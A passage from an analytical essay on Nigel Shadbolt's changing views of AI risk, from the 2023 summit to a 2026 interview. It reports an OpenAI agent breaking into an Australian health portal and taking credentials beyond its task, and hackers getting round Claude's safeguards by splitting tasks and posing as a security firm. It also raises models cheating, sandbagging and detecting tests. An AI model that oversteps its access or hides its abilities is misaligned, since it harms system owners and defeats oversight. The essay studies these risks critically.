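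The summit's agenda leaned towards extreme risks. Three of the four round tables on risk dealt with misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, and the fourth with AI's effects on society. Participants nevertheless said that current harms needed "the same energy, cross-disciplinary expertise, and urgency" as those at the frontier. Some also wanted AI in critical infrastructure to have an infallible off-switch, which Shadbolt and Hampson had treated as almost a matter of course in *The Digital Ape*.

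Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute made the distraction argument in its most concrete form. In the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* on the summit, he warned that governments should not use frontier AI as an excuse to avoid regulating well-established harms. Such an excuse could do damage even if nobody changed their mind about which harms matter. In Britain, however, ministers had already chosen to rely on existing regulators, without a new AI law, in their white paper of March 2023, two months before the extinction statement. The summit can't have caused that choice, though it may have made it easier to keep.

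It is also hard to tell from the funding whether concern about extinction drew money away from present harms. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and nobody knows what the Treasury would otherwise have done with it. Concern about extinction was at its height the week of the summit, but on the first day the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced that ten foundations would give more than $200 million to work on AI in the public interest, much of it on present harms.

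### The Institute's complaint

The Open Data Institute (ODI) had spent the summer asking the government to pay more attention to data. Ministers had proposed five principles for regulators to apply to AI. The ODI supported the general approach but wanted a sixth, on data, partly to correct the imbalance of power that grows as companies accumulate data. It repeated Shadbolt's February description of data as the feedstock of algorithms. In response to a separate consultation on large language models, the ODI asked for more transparency about data and models, more voices at the summit, and a British body to scan the horizon for developments in AI. Horizon scanning is a reasonable request, but it is hard to do without some speculation about systems that don't exist yet.

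On 30 October the Institute joined more than 100 organisations and individuals in an open letter to the prime minister. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes their complaint that the summit was a closed event, "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that wanted to shape the rules. The signatories were concerned about people fired or refused a loan by an algorithm, and argued that dealing with such harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks. This is partly true, since inspectors and rules for reporting accidents are useful against both, but a right to challenge a loan decision won't help against an engineered virus.

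After the summit, the Open Data Institute (2023) made two main criticisms. It called for urgent and extensive work on present harms alongside the work on frontier AI, which is more or less what the participants had said themselves. It also said that the Declaration did not mention data, although later in the same article it complained only of "limited acknowledgement". The milder wording is correct, because the Declaration lists data protection among the issues to address. The Institute could have made a stronger case by showing that data matters for extreme risks too. For example, removing papers on dangerous pathogens from a model's training text may make the model less useful to a terrorist.

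It is unclear whether Shadbolt attended the summit at Bletchley Park. The official list of attendees, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes the University of Oxford but not the Open Data Institute, and names no individuals. He did speak on 31 October at the AI Fringe, a public programme of events held alongside the summit. Neff's *AI Safety Summit Diary* (2023) reports that he said of frontier models that "there is nothing at home in the circuits" and that they "are not conscious and won't become so".

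That was firmer than his 2022 essay, in which he allowed that some future AI might become self-aware, though here he may have meant only the models of the day. It also did not answer the worry at the summit about loss of control, which could happen without an AI being self-aware.

Shadbolt also told the Fringe audience that week, "Technology that affects many people requires involvement from many people", and said he wanted schools to teach children a new kind of digital civics. Readers have to infer his criticism of the summit from remarks like these, because the explicit complaints come from the Institute he chaired.

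A week later, at the Institute's own conference, Tim Berners-Lee asked for AI that works for its user, as a doctor or lawyer does, and not for a big company. According to the Open Data Institute (2023), Shadbolt found this idea interesting. He also wanted people to have the right to appeal to a human about decisions made by machines. Loyal AI would not address his fear of bad actors, because they would have loyal assistants too. In December he took part in the Singapore Conference on AI, and his biography for the event lists the benchmarking of large language models among his research interests at Oxford.

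### "Yet to materialise"

The Open Data Institute went further in the summary of a 2024 white paper on data and AI, writing that existential risks "have yet to materialise" eighteen months into the "AI Summer". It added that experts disagreed on when, or whether, general intelligence would arrive.

The first statement is true but is hardly evidence of safety. Suppose one person thinks AI poses no risk of extinction and another puts the risk at an extremely high 10% a year. The pessimist would still give humanity about an 85% chance of surviving any eighteen months, so survival favours the optimist's view by only about 1.2 to 1. Most of the warnings were also about systems more capable than those of 2024, so both people would have expected eighteen months without a catastrophe.

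People can count car crashes or biased loan decisions and improve the rules as they go. There are no earlier cases of human extinction to count, and Swoboda and colleagues note that humanity would probably get only one chance to respond correctly to a dangerous superintelligence. Useful evidence therefore has to come from smaller failures, tests, and an understanding of how the systems work. The Institute reasoned the same way about its own subject. In the same summary, it warned that poor data practices could cause "model and business collapse", which had not materialised either.

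Shadbolt's second book with Roger Hampson, *As If Human*, also came out in 2024. Its central thesis is that people should judge what an AI system does as if a human being had done it. Shadbolt and Hampson still hold that machines lack sentience, feelings and versatile general intelligence. They argue that this excuses nobody, and that if it would be wrong for a bank clerk to turn down a customer unfairly or without explanation, it is wrong for the bank's software to do so.

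This improves on the old argument about self-aware machines, because whether a machine has an inner life no longer affects how people should judge its conduct. It could even apply to early signs that a system is slipping out of control. A company would sack an employee who hid mistakes from the auditors, and could treat a model that did so just as severely.

The thesis helps much less with a superintelligence. Moral standards restrain people partly because no person is vastly more capable than everyone else put together, so others can catch and punish an offender. People could judge a superintelligence by the same standards and find that it had behaved abominably, but they would also need a way to stop it.

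## A longer list of dangers, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 Shadbolt joined the Council for Science and Technology, which gives ministers scientific advice on matters that concern several departments. His biography in the ODI's announcement of a webinar on 25 November 2026, *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation*, also lists him as chair of AI@Oxford Research, the university's AI initiative, and as executive chair of the ODI. In June 2026 he talked to MPs about who controls the health service's data. In October he gave a Chinese news agency a longer list of things that could go wrong with AI than the one he had started with in 2015.

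### Leaving Palantir

The NHS's Federated Data Platform is software from the American company Palantir. It gives staff one place to look up waiting lists, beds, operating theatres and test results, which the NHS records in separate systems. The government signed the contract in 2023. On 16 June 2026 the House of Commons Health and Social Care Committee asked Shadbolt and two other witnesses whether the NHS could still leave.

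Shadbolt supported joining up the data, but worried about what the NHS would own if it changed supplier. The platform depends on a common data model, an agreed way to record everything from dates to the link between a patient and a bed. He expected NHS experts had supplied much of the knowledge in the model and Palantir's engineers had adapted it to the company's own format. He advised the MPs to get a warranty that the model contained none of the company's intellectual property. Palantir would also have learned a great deal about how hospitals work, and he thought taxpayers should keep some of the value of knowledge they had paid for.

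Matt Hennessy, the chief data and analytics officer for NHS Greater Manchester, said that using separate components lowers the risk, because a health service can replace one without ruining the rest. He agreed that places that had very little before Palantir arrived were now most at risk of being stuck with it. Shadbolt took Manchester as proof that alternatives exist, but called a fully sovereign replacement "a stretch". Ministers seem to have reached a similar view. According to the ODI newsletter *Clause and effect*, they decided in November to keep Palantir until 2029 because they need two more years to find British suppliers.

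An open data model would let the NHS replace one supplier with another, which is a more practical answer to concentration than anything Shadbolt proposed in 2023. It would help much less with the most capable AI models, because even a hospital that could switch freely between them would have only a few companies to choose from. The ODI raised the wider worry that power rests mainly with a small number of private companies when it introduced a webinar Shadbolt gave soon after the hearing.

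Shadbolt also told the MPs that people must design data systems to prevent misuse, because "it is not enough to rely on intent or goodwill". An ODI report from 2021 had set out 18 mechanisms for controlling who can use data, and for what. In 2020 he had relied mostly on norms, law and wiser deployment to keep AI safe, whereas Russell wanted a different kind of machine. Shadbolt was now arguing, as Russell had about AI, that safety should be built into the design of systems that hold patient records, and by October he was making the same argument about AI.

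### The October interview

Shadbolt spoke to Xinhua, China's state news agency, on 7 October 2026 at World Summit AI, a conference in the Netherlands. Shao (2026) reports three concerns in *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert*.

The first danger is misuse. AI can speed up the search for new medicines, but people could use the same abilities for cyber-attacks, fraud or biological weapons. The second is that AI systems "may pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways". Shadbolt said a highly capable system might cheat, hack into other systems or obtain credentials such as passwords in ways its developers had not anticipated.

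The third concern is that advanced AI may become difficult for people to control. Shao paraphrases this concern without quoting Shadbolt, and adds that he was "not primarily focused" on existential risks from a hypothetical superintelligence. Shadbolt still wanted researchers to keep examining the challenges of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop increasingly capable versions of themselves.

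Shadbolt thought safeguards and regulation were necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and wanted developers to build values into the systems as well. He asked which values these should be, and how anyone could be confident that nobody would persuade a model into "cheating, lying or pretending to be less capable than it is". He hoped that different societies could agree on some values, and saw parallels between Western ethical theories and Confucian thought. The comparison suited Xinhua, the news agency he was speaking to, but he had already objected in 2020 to the idea of a national race against Chinese AI. He wanted international cooperation to cover data, intellectual property, consent and the sharing of economic benefits as well as safety.

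The table compares the interview with what Shadbolt wrote and said in 2015.

| Subject | 2015 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-aware machines that turn on people | Not going to happen | Not mentioned |
| General intelligence | Nobody knows how to build it | Not mentioned, though superintelligence is still "hypothetical" |
| Harm that people do with AI | Drones and other "dumb-smart" systems, deployed at scale | Cyber-attacks, fraud and biological weapons |
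| Unexpected behaviour | Possible if people hand over control of parts of their lives | Possible in highly capable systems, which may cheat or hack |
| Machines too capable to correct | Set aside, because nobody could build one | AI may become hard to control, and self-improvement needs study |

A short interview is weak evidence that Shadbolt has abandoned the claims it leaves out. The clearest change is in how he connects danger with ability. In 2015 he attributed the danger to machines that understood too little, but by 2026 he saw ability itself as a source of danger, since only a capable system can hack its way to a goal.

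In his remark about superintelligence, Shadbolt describes where he focuses his attention but doesn't estimate any probability. The remark is in slight tension with his interest in AI self-improvement, the main way people expect superintelligence to come about. In 2014 Hawking warned about an AI that would redesign itself ever faster, and Shadbolt now wants researchers to study that process.

### Misuse in computers and in laboratories

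The evidence for the first concern is much stronger for cyber-attacks than for biology. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at only a few points. The hackers got round the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm.

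Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work. Still, a few people had handed Claude most of a job that used to require a team of skilled intruders. Shadbolt's 2023 view that AI is no more open to misuse than any other technology looks even harder to defend now.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. This is reassuring up to a point, but a trial of that size can miss a modest effect, the models dated from mid-2025, and a trained biologist might get more out of them than a novice.

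The two results are compatible. A cyber-attack happens entirely in software, so the model can do most of the work itself. In a laboratory, a person still has to handle the cells and the equipment, and written advice is of limited help with that.

### The Australian health portal

Shao, not Shadbolt, illustrated the second concern with an OpenAI agent that reportedly breached an Australian health-data portal in June. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software much as a person would. The breach did happen, and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models entered government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

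According to Stone (2026), in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*, the task was to find figures on Australia's spending on medicines. OpenAI's account, quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026), is that the model ran commands on the portal, retrieved files and credentials, and wrote files of its own. The company found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, who compared the portal's security to a fence that was not particularly high. The agent climbed it after failing to get the information, he said, and "it wasn't asked to". (That report dates the breach to 18 July, but Stone gives 18 June and OpenAI also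 says June.)

The agent didn't need to be self-aware to cause trouble. Its task included the one thing people wanted, the spending figures, but apparently left out much that they took for granted, such as staying out of other people's computers. This fits Russell's argument about badly specified goals well.

Shadbolt's older advice about deploying AI wisely fits this case less well, because OpenAI had not deployed the model. Letting an experimental agent reach live websites may count as natural stupidity. But to avoid the mistake, OpenAI's staff would have needed to predict what the agent might do there, and Shadbolt's second concern is that developers often can't.

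OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. Australia's security agencies had not noticed it either. The company took another 30 days to tell the government, in an email to a department's general address. People can't use the power switch in *The Digital Ape* if they don't know they need it. The delay is also a problem for the approach Shadbolt recommended to MPs in 2023, in which regulators respond to harms as they learn about them. That approach depends on companies noticing harms and reporting them promptly. A week before the news broke, OpenAI had announced a framework for tracking and disclosing such incidents.

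The damage was small, and nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent resisted its operators. The case therefore supports Shadbolt's concern about unexpected behaviour but provides little evidence about whether people could lose control of AI altogether.

A global agreement on values would not have prevented the breach. Utilitarians and Confucians would both object to breaking into a health portal to answer a question about spending, and judging by its apology, OpenAI does too. The company failed to make a model act on a value that hardly anyone disputes, which suggests that Shadbolt's question about confidence is much harder than his question about which values to choose. A model may answer every ethics question correctly and still take a forbidden shortcut in the middle of a long task. If it can also hide its abilities, a good test result may show only that the model detected the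 test.

### General intelligence, eleven years on

Shadbolt's 2015 phrase, "slivers of smart behaviour", no longer describes the best AI. By July 2025, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems in the final of the leading university programming contest, where the best human team solved 11.

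The models also produce new results. In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which the company's Gemini models write programs, test them automatically and improve the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a famous method from 1969 needs.

Deep Blue's skill at chess was almost useless for anything else, whereas general-purpose models can do difficult mathematics, write software and break into a government website, as happened in Australia.

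It is harder to judge whether this amounts to general intelligence. A contest problem is clearly stated, and the judges can check the answer. In much ordinary work, someone first has to decide what the problem is, and it may take months to find out whether the solution was any good. Success in contests is weaker evidence about that kind of work.

So a careful person could still deny that general intelligence has arrived, but would find it much harder to maintain that nobody knows how to approach it. Engineers have come this far without the general theory of AI that Shadbolt said was missing in 2017. His 2015 reply to Bostrom depended on people continuing not to know how to approach general intelligence, and in October 2026 he did not repeat the claim that nobody knows.

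### AI that works on AI

For AI to improve itself recursively, it has to be able to do AI research. AlphaEvolve was an early measured example of this. It found a faster way to do a calculation that Google uses heavily in training Gemini, and Google DeepMind reported that this cut the training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, Gemini had slightly sped up its own development. But the method works only where a computer can score each attempt automatically, and decisions about which experiments are worth running are much harder to score.

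As a rough estimate, if agents did a share *p* of AI research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is about 1.3 times as fast if agents did a quarter of the work, and twice as fast if they did half. These assumptions are generous, and the real gain would probably be smaller, because people have to find and repair the agents' failures and experiments still have to wait for computing power.

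At a share of 90% the same formula gives a speed-up of 10, and at 99% it gives 100. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when people do only a little of the work and much of that may be checking the agents. A company racing its competitors would be strongly tempted to cut the checking. People could then lose control of AI through the kind of carelessness Shadbolt has warned about since 2015, even if no machine resisted them.
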